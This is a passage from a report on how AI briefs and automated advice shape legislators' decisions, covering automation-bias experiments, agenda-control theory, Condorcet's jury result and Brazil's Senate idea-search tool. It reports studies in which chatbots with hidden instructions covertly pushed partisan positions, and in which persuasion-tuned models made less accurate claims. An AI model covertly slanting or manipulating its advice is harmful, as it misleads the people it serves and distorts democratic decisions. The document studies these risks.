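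Judges in Kentucky showed a similar pattern in real cases. In 2011 the state began requiring judges to consider a computed risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise research by Megan Stevenson, who found that releases rose at first but that the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Kentucky elects its judges, so this is rare evidence of how elected officials treat automated advice in their work, although sentencing and bail decisions are very different from decisions about a transport plan.

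### Chatbots with a hidden party

Participants in the school experiments all received advice in the same format and could not ask questions about it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, let people talk to a chatbot. They recruited 299 Americans online, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and randomly gave each person one of three versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. Hidden instructions made one version argue from a liberal position and another from a conservative one, while the third was neutral. Participants did not know that the chatbot might be biased.

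In one task, participants rated their support for two obscure policies, discussed each with the chatbot and rated them again. Some discussed covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage and which conservatives tend to favour. Fisher and colleagues compared the changes in support with those of people who had used the neutral version. On the policies that conservatives usually support, Democrats who had talked to the conservative chatbot became more favourable, and their odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high (logistic regression coefficient 0.98). Republicans who had talked to the liberal chatbot became less favourable, and their odds of such a shift were a little less than half as high (coefficient −0.79).

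The conservative chatbot didn't significantly increase Republicans' support for conservative policies, perhaps because they already supported them. The liberal chatbot didn't increase support for the liberal policies more than the neutral chatbot did, because the neutral one had already moved both parties in that direction.

The other task was closer to a legislator's work. Participants played a city mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They entered an initial budget, received the chatbot's comments, discussed them and then entered a final budget. These are the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot leaned against their party.

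| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The two groups mirror each other, except for the last figure in the Republican column, which could be chance. Each group moved about 8.4% of the budget from the services its own party tends to favour to those the other party favours. People did not resist this advice, contrary to what selective adherence predicts.

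About 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, but they were swayed roughly as much as those who hadn't noticed. People who said they knew more than average about AI were swayed somewhat less on some measures, but Fisher and colleagues had too few of them to be sure.

The chatbots persuaded mainly through the subjects they emphasised. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in rhetorical technique between the three versions. However, the conservative version emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal version emphasised a more equitable society and vulnerable residents.

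The budget task left participants open to influence, since everyone had to exchange at least three messages with the chatbot, nearly half asked for its opinion of their budget, and no one would have to defend the result to voters. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the changes may not have lasted. They also slanted the chatbot deliberately, so the experiment shows what a covert instruction can do but doesn't measure how far an ordinary chatbot would sway people.

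### Newer models and writing aids

GPT-3.5-turbo is obsolete, but much larger studies with newer models also found that chatbots change political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is a problem for briefs because a busy reader may take a dense set of facts as a sign of quality.

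Views of candidates were harder to change in the United States. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues report that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris shifted likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale before the 2024 election. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland shifted opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans already had strong opinions of Harris and Trump, while probably few people in Fisher's experiment felt strongly about covenant marriage.

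These chatbots were told to persuade, unlike most briefing tools. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment closer to normal use. Participants said whether they favoured proposals such as a single public health insurance scheme for all Americans. Before answering some of the questions, they spent at least three minutes with a chatbot, which they could ask for an explanation, pros and cons, or a debate. They still became up to five percentage points more likely to share the chatbot's position.

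A legislator may also pick up an opinion while software helps her write. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an experiment in which a chatbot writing assistant shifted both the opinions in the text and the writer's own opinions afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), tested autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a sentence as someone types. More than 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking, some with suggestions that favoured one side. The people who saw those suggestions shifted their attitudes towards that side, and warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent it.

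Suggested wording could matter more than a recommendation to a councillor drafting an amendment. If she accepts a sentence saying that the review should last 24 months "to allow a full assessment", she may come to believe that a shorter review would be inadequate. She would then defend the 24 months in committee as her own idea.

These results differ from the Dutch ones, where about nine people in ten overrode the score, probably because the participants had different information to go on. Participants on the imaginary school board saw a written evaluation next to each score, and the two visibly disagreed. Those who discussed covenant marriage with a chatbot had no competing source, and the chatbot supplied most of the facts as well as the opinion. People seem fairly good at rejecting automated advice that contradicts evidence they can see, but much worse at allowing for evidence that a system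 never showed them. If so, a councillor who reads an automated brief is less likely to be misled if she also reads the officials' report.

### How much weight?

Following advice is seldom all or nothing, especially when the decision is a number. Researchers measure a partial response as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a councillor expects 400 applications to a grant scheme, the system predicts 600, and she settles on 500, the advice gets a weight of 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5.

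In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people on a university course play a city manager who makes forecasts of this kind. Participants made a first forecast, saw advice and then gave a final forecast. The researchers fixed the advice beforehand and varied only whether they labelled it as coming from a municipal decision-support system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When participants saw advice from one source, they gave it a weight of 0.65 if it came from the municipal system and 0.55 if it came from either of the others. These estimates are imprecise, and another way of averaging the same data gives the human expert the most weight, so the experiment is not good evidence that people prefer a machine's forecast to a person's.

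When participants saw both AI sources, they gave a weight of 0.37 to the municipal system, 0.28 to the personal assistant and 0.35 to their own first forecast. They had also given their own forecast 0.35 when the municipal system was the only adviser. The forecasting tasks were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a second AI opinion reduces the influence of the first and has little effect on how much people trust their own judgement.

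An adviser can take advantage of this. Suppose the true number of applications will be 500 and an official knows that the councillor's chatbot will say 560. If the official reports 440 instead of 500, the average of the two is correct. Liu and Sinchaisri tested this policy, in which the adviser errs as far in one direction as the chatbot does in the other. Participants' average error was 24.9 with the adjusted advice and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the difference was too uncertain to count as an improvement. The adjustment can't work perfectly, because people keep some weight on their first guess. With a first guess of 530 and the weights above, the councillor would end up at

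0.35 × 530 + 0.37 × 440 + 0.28 × 560 ≈ 505

An official could use the same arithmetic to lead the councillor to expect any number of applications, including a false one such as 450. The more predictable her chatbot's answers were, the easier this would be.

Participants often went without the second opinion when getting it took effort. In some rounds they had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's forecast. They obtained it 51% of the time when the code had four characters, but only 25% of the time when it had ten, partly because many ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in these rounds. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A councillor who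 can find the relevant appendix in one click will probably check more claims than one who has to search a 400-page file.

### Under time pressure

Legislators often decide in a hurry, and Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affects experts. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

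The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But they also moved towards the AI's figure when it was wrong. This is anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen.

| | Weight on own earlier estimate | Weight on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
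| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |

A separate measure of reliance on the AI, averaged for each person, also rose significantly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced professionals relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so their confidence was not a sign of independent judgement.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias separately. A common genetic test needs a tissue sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and they counted cases in which someone first put an image on the correct side of that line and then switched to the wrong side, where the AI had put it. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (about 7%), equally often with and without the time limit, but the average error in these cases was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it.

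The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake. The rate must have been higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right. But some experts might have crossed the 25% line on a second look even without the AI, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often that happens.

A ten-second countdown is also unlike the time pressure on legislators, which comes from the amount they have to read. The main effect of that pressure may be that they never make a first estimate. The pathologists made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, but a councillor who reads the brief first has no earlier judgement to weigh against it.

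### Why elected members may respond differently

Politicians have stronger opinions than most people in these experiments, so they should be harder to persuade. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, gave 954 Danish politicians information about public services that clearly supported one conclusion. The politicians often misread it when the correct reading went against their attitudes. Giving them more evidence made them rely on their prior attitudes even more, contrary to what the researchers expected. If AI briefs have the same effect, adding six more studies to a summary about privatising bus routes may mainly give each side more evidence to quote.

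Korea's president, who cited Gemini for a view he already held, fits this pattern, and so does ordinary party discipline. Once a party has settled its position on a bill, most of its members will vote that way whatever a brief recommends, so the advice can only matter before then or on details the party hasn't considered.

Having to defend her vote in front of opponents and journalists gives a legislator a reason to check what she says, but it may also lead her to give up a well-founded view because it is unpopular. Dur, Non and colleagues (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, found that Dutch politicians adjusted the opinions they expressed about testing policies by experiment to fit what the researchers told them voters thought. A brief that reports public support for an option could therefore influence a legislator even if she ignores its recommendation.

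Fear of blame can also make people stick to automated advice. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy note in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that officials adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions, and that ethicists expect them to worry about punishment if they depart from the advice. A councillor who voted against the option that the council's own system ranked first would have to explain that vote if things went badly. The Dutch civil servants, by contrast, had just seen a government fall after officials trusted an algorithm, and they became wary of algorithms.

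Members are also easier to influence because they have little time and vote on many subjects they know little about. Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) reports that a growing number of Kansas legislators use chatbots to keep up with fast-moving sessions, and that no rules restrict this use. One legislator, Sean Willcott, told a committee that AI had helped write part of his remarks about AI. A pathologist looks at tissue every day, but a member may vote on fishing quotas in the morning and data protection in the afternoon, as new to both subjects as someone hearing about covenant marriage for the first time.

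A member's preferences and beliefs can also favour different choices. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, mathematically model an AI that tilts its advice for political reasons. In the model, better-informed people receive more informative and less tilted advice. The tilt does the least harm when someone's preferences and beliefs favour the same choice, and the most when they conflict. For example, a slanted brief would do little harm to a councillor who wants fewer cars and already believes that closing Mill Road would achieve this. It could do more harm to one who wants fewer cars but suspects that closure would only push traffic into the next street, because it could change her vote. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that people who worry about echo chambers overlook members who are undecided because their facts and values conflict.

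Experiments on how elected politicians respond to AI advice are hard to find, though researchers can recruit politicians for such studies. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an online experiment with 232 US mayors, city council members, county commissioners and school board officials. It tested how they responded to evidence about policies that conservatives or liberals favour, and did not involve AI advice. That sample would be nearly large enough to repeat Fisher's budget task with people who vote on real budgets.

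Until someone does, the safest guess is that the same member behaves differently from one item to the next. The councillor has campaigned on Mill Road for years and residents will be watching, so she will probably use whatever in the brief supports her and dismiss the rest. She has no opinion on the drainage standards in the same plan, no second source and only ten minutes to spend on them, so she is likely to accept what the brief says.

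## How can a list of options decide the outcome?

A councillor who ignores a brief's recommendation will still usually choose from the options it lists. Long before language models existed, political scientists worked out how whoever controls such a list can decide the result, even when every member votes freely. Most of their theory is about chairs, committees and officials with formal powers over what gets a vote. A briefing tool has no such powers, so only part of the theory applies to it.

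### Issues that never come up

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American sociologists kept finding that a small elite ran the country's cities, while political scientists kept finding that many groups shared power. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, argued that each camp's methods had predetermined its conclusions. The political scientists studied decisions by looking at who proposed measures and who blocked them. This method misses cases in which a group uses its power to keep an issue from ever reaching a decision.

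Bachrach and Baratz take one of their examples from Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. A citizens' commission there had never initiated or vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. They replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. Dahl himself had noted how good the mayor was at guessing what the commission would accept.

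In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) named this practice "nondecision-making", which means limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. The people who benefit may not know they are doing it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them.

Suppose every brief on congestion leaves out road pricing. The committee never rejects road pricing, and the minutes don't mention it. Under the strict definition in Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 paper, this would not count as power, because power requires one side to give way for fear of a penalty, and an omission threatens nobody. The omission is closer to what they called manipulation, which leaves the other person no real choice. It is harder to resist than a threat because the councillor doesn't know it has happened.

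A later critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), objected that the concept mixes up covert control with a general bias in how a community works, and that it does little to help empirical research. These are different problems in a briefing tool. A supplier might instruct the system never to mention road pricing, or the system might omit a scheme without anyone having decided to exclude it, because its training text hardly mentioned it. The complaint about research has less force for software, because a researcher can rerun a briefing system, unlike ten years of New Haven politics, and compare the options it lists with those that other councils have considered.

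Software can also push issues onto an agenda. Medaglia warns that systems optimised for engagement can steer public attention and so create public priorities instead of reflecting them. This applies more to social media feeds than to briefing tools, but councillors may learn what residents care about partly from such feeds.

### The order of the votes

Once several options are on the agenda, the order in which a committee votes on them can determine which one wins. Suppose a transport committee has fifteen members in three equal groups and must choose between a bus lane, a cycle track and the existing parking on Mill Road, which has room for only one.

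| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members | Bus lane | Cycle track | Parking |
| Five members | Cycle track | Parking | Bus lane |
| Five members | Parking | Bus lane | Cycle track |

Of the fifteen members, ten prefer the bus lane to the cycle track, ten prefer the cycle track to parking, and ten prefer parking to the bus lane. Each option therefore loses to one of the others by ten votes to five, a pattern called a voting cycle. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, she can get any result she likes by choosing which two go first.

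| First vote | Option held back | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if members think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lane or cycle track | Parking | Parking | Cycle track |
| Cycle track or parking | Bus lane | Bus lane | Parking |
| Parking or bus lane | Cycle track | Cycle track | Bus lane |

Voting sincerely means choosing the preferred option in each vote without considering the next vote. Members who think ahead do better. In the top row, supporters of the bus lane can see that it would win the first vote and then lose to parking, which they like least. They vote for the cycle track instead, and it goes on to beat parking. But the order still decides the result, and a chair who expects members to think ahead can use the order in a different row.

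Most plans vary in more than one respect, such as how much to spend and where to spend it. With two or more such dimensions, there is almost never an option that beats all the others. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that such cycles then let a chair use a series of majority votes to lead members from almost any option to any other. The proof assumed that members judge each plan by its distance from their own ideal, and McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended it to much more general preferences. The option that wins the last vote can even be one that every member likes less than some other available option.

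Suppose three wards share £90,000 for road repairs, and each ward's councillor cares only about her own ward's share. The figures are in thousands of pounds.

| Proposal | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current budget | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First proposal | 45 | 45 | 0 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 46 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | B and C |

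Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one. After three votes, every ward has less than it started with and £87,000 is unspent.

No real chair could do this easily. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that she would have to know every member's preferences, and that members would have to vote sincerely and change sides for tiny gains. Parliamentary procedure in Britain and America also normally puts the status quo into the last vote. In the ward example, the last vote would then be between the third proposal and the current budget, and the third proposal would lose three votes to none.

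Feld and colleagues also proved that it is much easier to move a committee towards the centre of its members' preferences than away from it. Their analysis uses the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the members' ideal points on either side. If the yolk is small, the members are spread fairly evenly around a central point, and a chair who wants an extreme result may need an impractically long series of votes.

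Earlier work found that members who think ahead greatly reduce the chair's power, but it assumed one particular type of agenda. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that committees in the US Congress often use other types, and that when these are included, the agenda has more influence even over members who think ahead.

None of this gives a briefing tool much power by itself, because people still set the order of votes, as the Speaker does in Italy's Chamber of Deputies. However, AI could forecast how each member would vote on each pair of options, which McKelvey's chair needs to know and real chairs don't. FiscalNote already sells forecasts of whether a bill will pass. A chair with accurate forecasts of each member's votes could plan a sequence that she would otherwise have to guess, and members without the same forecasts would find it hard to think ahead.

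### Take it or leave it

Holding the status quo back until the last vote limits a chair's power, but she can still choose which proposal runs against it. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much this choice benefits her. They had in mind American referendums on school budgets, in which officials propose an amount and voters can only accept or reject it.

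Suppose a council spends £40 million a year on buses. Its median member would like to spend £60 million, while half of her colleagues want to spend more than that and half want to spend less. She dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. The transport director would like to spend £90 million, and only he can make a proposal. If the council rejects it, spending stays at £40 million.

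The director can't get £90 million, because that is £30 million more than the median member wants, while the current budget is only £20 million less. But she will accept £80 million, which is no further from her ideal than £40 million is. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that people vote yes when they are indifferent.) Everyone who wants more than £60 million also prefers £80 million to £40 million, so the proposal passes. In general, the most that can pass is

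2 × median member's ideal − current spending = 2 × 60 − 40 = 80

If members can amend the proposal freely, the outcome returns to £60 million. Someone proposes that amount, and it beats any higher figure with the votes of the median member and everyone who wants less, and any lower figure with the votes of the median member and everyone who wants more.

The director's advantage depends on how bad the current situation is. These figures are in millions of pounds.

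| Current spending | Most the median member will accept | Result if only the director proposes | Result with free amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| 50 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

At £20 million, the director could get £100 million approved but stops at the £90 million he wants. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, although in standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. For the same reason, a rule meant to restrain officials can help them spend more. If every tax needs approval and the alternative is no service at all, voters may approve more than they would have spent if officials could raise a moderate amount without asking.

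A director who wanted to spend only £30 million would make no proposal, because he prefers the current £40 million to anything higher. Spending would stay the same although a majority wanted more, and the council would never vote on an increase. Bachrach and Baratz would have called this a nondecision.

The proposer in this model can be honest. Romer and Rosenthal describe a typical one as a professional, such as a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the service matters to the community.

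They also assume that the law fixes what happens after a rejection and that everyone knows what would happen. A councillor often learns this from a brief. If the brief wrongly says that bus spending will fall to £30 million without the plan, the most she will accept rises from £80 million to £90 million, and the director gets everything he wants. She may check the figures for the options carefully but give much less attention to the paragraph headed "do nothing".

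### Advice without a veto

Romer and Rosenthal trace the proposer's power to "barriers to entry", obstacles that stop others from proposing alternatives. A briefing tool creates no formal barrier. If it recommends spending £80 million on buses, any councillor whose council allows amendments can propose £60 million. The tool can still steer her if finding and drafting that amendment takes more effort than it is worth.

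As an illustration, suppose the median member measures this trouble in the same units as the budget. Her search cost, *c*, is how many millions of pounds she will let spending miss her ideal before she does the work of preparing an alternative. If the tool suggests an amount above £60 million, she amends it only when the excess is greater than *c*. The highest suggestion that survives, in millions of pounds, is therefore

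60 + *c*, up to a limit of 80

The tool can shift the result by up to *c*. If *c* is zero, meaning she can find a better option without effort, the result is £60 million. If *c* is 12, a suggestion of £72 million passes. If *c* is 20 or more, the tool has as much influence as an official with the sole right to make proposals, because the only remaining limit is that the council can reject the plan.

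A deadline can make it much harder to search for other options. The Auckland councillors who received updated papers on the morning of their meeting could hardly have costed an alternative. Small obstacles may matter too, as the typed codes did in Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment.

The illustration also assumes that the councillor knows a better option exists. If she believes the brief covers everything worth considering, she won't look for other options, even if looking would take her only five minutes.

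However, only one member has to do the work. If a colleague also wants £60 million and has a search cost of 3, no suggestion above £63 million is safe, unless each of them waits for the other to act. Opponents can also help. A councillor who wants to spend £30 million could respond to the £72 million suggestion by proposing £49 million, which the median member would prefer because it is £11 million from her ideal rather than £12 million. The director might then offer £70 million, and further proposals could move closer to £60 million. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether such competition would bring spending all the way to the median member's ideal or leave the original proposer with some advantage.

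AI can also reduce the effort of searching for alternatives, which counts against the entrenchment claim. Before language models existed, officials' reports and lobbyists' drafts had the same advantage as an automated suggestion, and a part-time councillor without staff could do little about it. Rosário got a complete ordinance from one short prompt. *Fluência sem compreensão* (Silveira e Silva, 2026), a study published by the Brazilian Senate's research centre, finds that generative AI has made it drastically easier to produce text that looks like a bill.

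Text that looks like a bill may not work as one, though, so someone still has to check it. Suppose the search cost of 12 consists of 2 for finding an alternative, 6 for drafting it and 4 for checking it. If AI reduces finding and drafting to 1 each but leaves checking at 4, the total falls to 6. The highest suggestion that survives then falls from £72 million to £66 million, so the tool can steer the outcome half as far as before.

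This works only if the alternative comes from another source. A system that leaves a neighbouring town's scheme out of its first answer may well leave it out again when the councillor asks for more options. According to AlgorithmWatch, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He asks for two or three more ideas, thinks about them and prompts again, usually four or five times. His ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Getting each extra idea takes him almost no effort, but if he stays with one chatbot, all of its ideas may have the same gaps.

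### One adviser for everyone

When many members rely on the same adviser, a legislature also loses one of the benefits of having many members. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that a large group can be right much more often than any of its members. Suppose 101 members vote on a question that has a correct answer, such as whether closing Mill Road will reduce traffic in the town. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least 51 members are, and the probability of that is

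the sum, from k = 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101 − k) ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 101. If all 101 members follow one adviser who is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

Much of the benefit disappears even if most members still think for themselves.

| Members who follow the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
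|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 21 | 71% |
| 31 | 61% |
| 101 | 60% |

When the adviser is wrong, its 21 followers all vote the wrong way. For the majority to be right, at least 51 of the other 80 members must then be right, and on average only 48 are.

If a better system is right 90% of the time, a legislature in which everyone follows it is also right 90% of the time, which is still worse than the 98% for an independent majority. But if members on their own are right only 52% of the time, an independent majority is right about 66% of the time, and following the system would be a big improvement. On a technical subject such as drainage standards, members' accuracy may be closer to 52%.

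Real legislators have never been independent in this sense, because they belong to parties and read the same report from officials. If a whole committee used to rely on that report, replacing it with one AI brief would not make the members' errors more alike, and reading both could make them less alike. The calculation also doesn't apply to choices without a correct answer, such as whether bus passengers matter more than people who need to park.

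AlgorithmWatch applies the same concern to government offices. If officials all prompt chatbots in similar ways, their apparent consensus may only reflect similarity among the chatbots' answers. An official can't detect this by reviewing her own brief, only by comparing briefs across the office. A minister who receives the same recommendation from three departments may reasonably take it as confirmation, even though all three may have relied on similar chatbot answers.

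Using several products may not solve the problem. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs that seemed to follow a simple formula, and observers found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot. Even if it did not, officials who compared several chatbots could have received the same poor answer from each.

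The best experimental evidence that AI suggestions narrow the range of ideas comes from a study of fiction writing. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories were also more alike. AI suggestions could similarly improve individual amendments while reducing the number of distinct proposals. Nobody appears to have tested this in a legislature, where members also get ideas from constituents and party colleagues.

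Chatbots adapt to their users, as in AlgorithmWatch's test with the two German politicians' offices, and this may prevent complete convergence. If such adaptation is common, opposing parties will keep disagreeing, but members of the same party could all make the same mistake because they tend to phrase their questions alike.

Software can also preserve minority opinions if its designers want it to. Medaglia describes experiments that tested the "Habermas Machine", a language-model system that writes statements a divided group can agree on, with more than 5,000 people. It did this better than human mediators while including criticism from the minority. A legislator who received only the agreed statement would still have only one option, however fairly the system had produced it.

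### Brazil's unread proposals

Since 2012, Brazil's Senate has let the public propose laws on its e-Cidadania website, which is intended to widen the range of ideas that reach the Senate's drafters. The Senate screens ideas before publishing them, and any idea that gets 20,000 endorsements within four months goes to its human rights committee. According to Senado Notícias' *Ideias enviadas via e-Cidadania viraram projetos de lei em 2026* (2026), only 19 ideas reached at least 20,000 endorsements between January and September 2026, and five of those became bills.

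The new tool gives the other ideas a second chance. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Cidadãos ajudam a escrever projetos de lei com ferramenta de inteligência artificial* (2026) quotes Beatrix Rey of ModParl on how it works. When a senator asks the Senate's legislative consultants for help preparing a bill, AI searches the e-Cidadania database for ideas on the same theme and highlights those that might contribute to the text or its justification. The consultants can choose which ideas to include and credit them in the bill's justification. Rey argues that this makes the Senate's attention to the public depend less on how well people can mobilise support online.

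Senators already had the right to turn ideas from the website into bills. A Senado Federal booklet explains this to them and suggests that they mention where an idea came from and how many supporters it had. Senators and consultants lacked time to search a large archive. In terms of the bus budget, the tool lowers *c*, and the alternatives it finds come from members of the public instead of a model's training text.

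It also adds a filter that is harder to see than the old one. A person whose idea stops at 19,000, short of the 20,000 threshold, knows why it failed. The new tool selects ideas by their similarity to a bill that a senator has already requested, and then a consultant chooses among them. The tool may miss a good idea because its author used unusual words. In a bill's justification, the drafters can credit the ideas they used without listing those they passed over.

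The tool is also better at adding content to bills than at putting new subjects on the agenda. Suppose someone proposes free transport to dialysis clinics. If a senator is already preparing a bill on patient transport, the search may find the proposal even if only twelve people have endorsed it. If no senator has asked for a bill on anything similar, nothing prompts a search for it, and the proposal still needs 20,000 endorsements.

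The Senate's figures for 2026 include only the ideas that passed the threshold, so they can't show how many others have reached a bill through the tool. A useful record would list, for each bill, the ideas the search highlighted and the ones the consultants used. Researchers could then check whether the tool mostly finds neglected proposals or already popular ones.

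## Who gains influence when advice is automated?

The Brazilian Senate's search tool could give more influence to people whose proposals missed the threshold, and to the consultants who choose among the results. Tools that advise legislators could also help members scrutinise plans they used to approve without question, or add to the advantage that the executive and its officials already have over members. They might make it easier for lobbyists to supply bills, and might let the firms behind the models influence what every user reads. Language models are too new for anyone to have measured such shifts in legislatures, but researchers did study who gained influence after governments began computerising their information in the 1960s.

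### Computers in city hall

In the 1970s a research programme based at the University of California, Irvine, examined who benefited from computers in American local government. Danziger, Dutton, Kling and Kraemer reported the results in *Computers and Politics* (1982). They found that computing tends to strengthen whoever already controls a government, a pattern they called reinforcement politics.

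*The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (Kraemer and Dutton, 1979) tested the reinforcement prediction against four others, using data collected in 42 cities in 1976. The others were that computers would favour professional managers, technical experts, elected politicians or a mixture of all three. If reinforcement was right, the winner would vary from city to city, with a powerful mayor gaining in one and a manager hired by the council to run the city gaining in another.

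The researchers surveyed officials and spent about three person-weeks on a case study of each city. They judged whether computer-based information had changed each group's influence. Planners and top managers had each gained influence in about 27% of the cities, mayors in 19% and department heads in 18%. Councils had gained in only 5% and lost in 20%, and were the only group that generally lost influence more often than it gained it.

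The gains also depended on who already held power. Mayors tended to gain in cities with strong mayors, and managers in cities run by managers. In larger cities, where departments had more autonomy, influence tended to move towards planners and departments. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that reinforcement of existing power fitted the evidence best.

The shifts were small, partly because officials didn't use the systems much. Each kind of official made general use of data about the city's people and economy in only about a tenth of the cities. The ratings came from investigators who visited each city at a single point in time and had to reconstruct how influence had changed. Planners were becoming more important anyway because federal grants required more analysis and reporting, so the grants may explain some of the influence attributed to computers.

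Control over purchasing helps explain the pattern. *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations* (Kraemer and Kling, 1985) uses a survey of more than 700 local governments, about 80% of which replied. Kraemer and Kling classified 264 known uses of computers by whether each served the public or the administration, and by how much control it gave officials over people. About 19% of these uses, such as dispatching fire engines, served the public and gave officials little control, but such uses made up only about 12% of what governments had installed. Kraemer and Kling attribute the choices to the interests of those in charge, but they accept that traditional activities such as accounting were easier to computerise and brought benefits sooner.

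Council officials today might make a similar choice and buy software that helps them write reports faster, but none that helps councillors find the weak points in those reports. However, a councillor in the 1970s could not have bought her own mainframe, whereas a councillor today can open a chatbot account without asking anyone. Reinforcement should be weaker now if it depended on control of expensive machines, but cheap chatbots will make less difference if it depended on control of the documents and staff.

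### Rival models in Washington

In 1977 researchers at a West German national laboratory asked the Irvine group why American agencies routinely used computer models of policy when German ministries did not. The researchers had built a technically successful model that predicted how many students would take up government aid, but the ministries had shown little interest. The question led to a study of US federal agencies and to the book *Datawars* (1987), by Kraemer, Dickhoven, Tierney and King.

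Two members of the team explain the result in *Models, Facts, and the Policy Process* (King and Kraemer, 1992). American models were no better than German ones, and the agencies had no special method of introducing them. Politicians and officials used models because the models were effective in arguments over policy. In West Germany, a few independent bodies such as the federal statistics office controlled the technical work and avoided political fights, because losing one could damage their reputation for correctness.

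Kraemer and King (1986), in *Computer-Based Models for Policy Making*, report that the agency responsible for a programme usually got a model first, and its rivals followed so they could answer its figures. In 1976 the House Agriculture Committee built its own simple forecasting model for proposals on food stamps, which help poor households buy food. Conservatives on the committee had said that the established model, MATH, had a liberal bias. Kraemer and King call this counter-modelling. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) sometimes ran the same models as the health and welfare department to check the department's figures, which Kraemer and King call accountability modelling.

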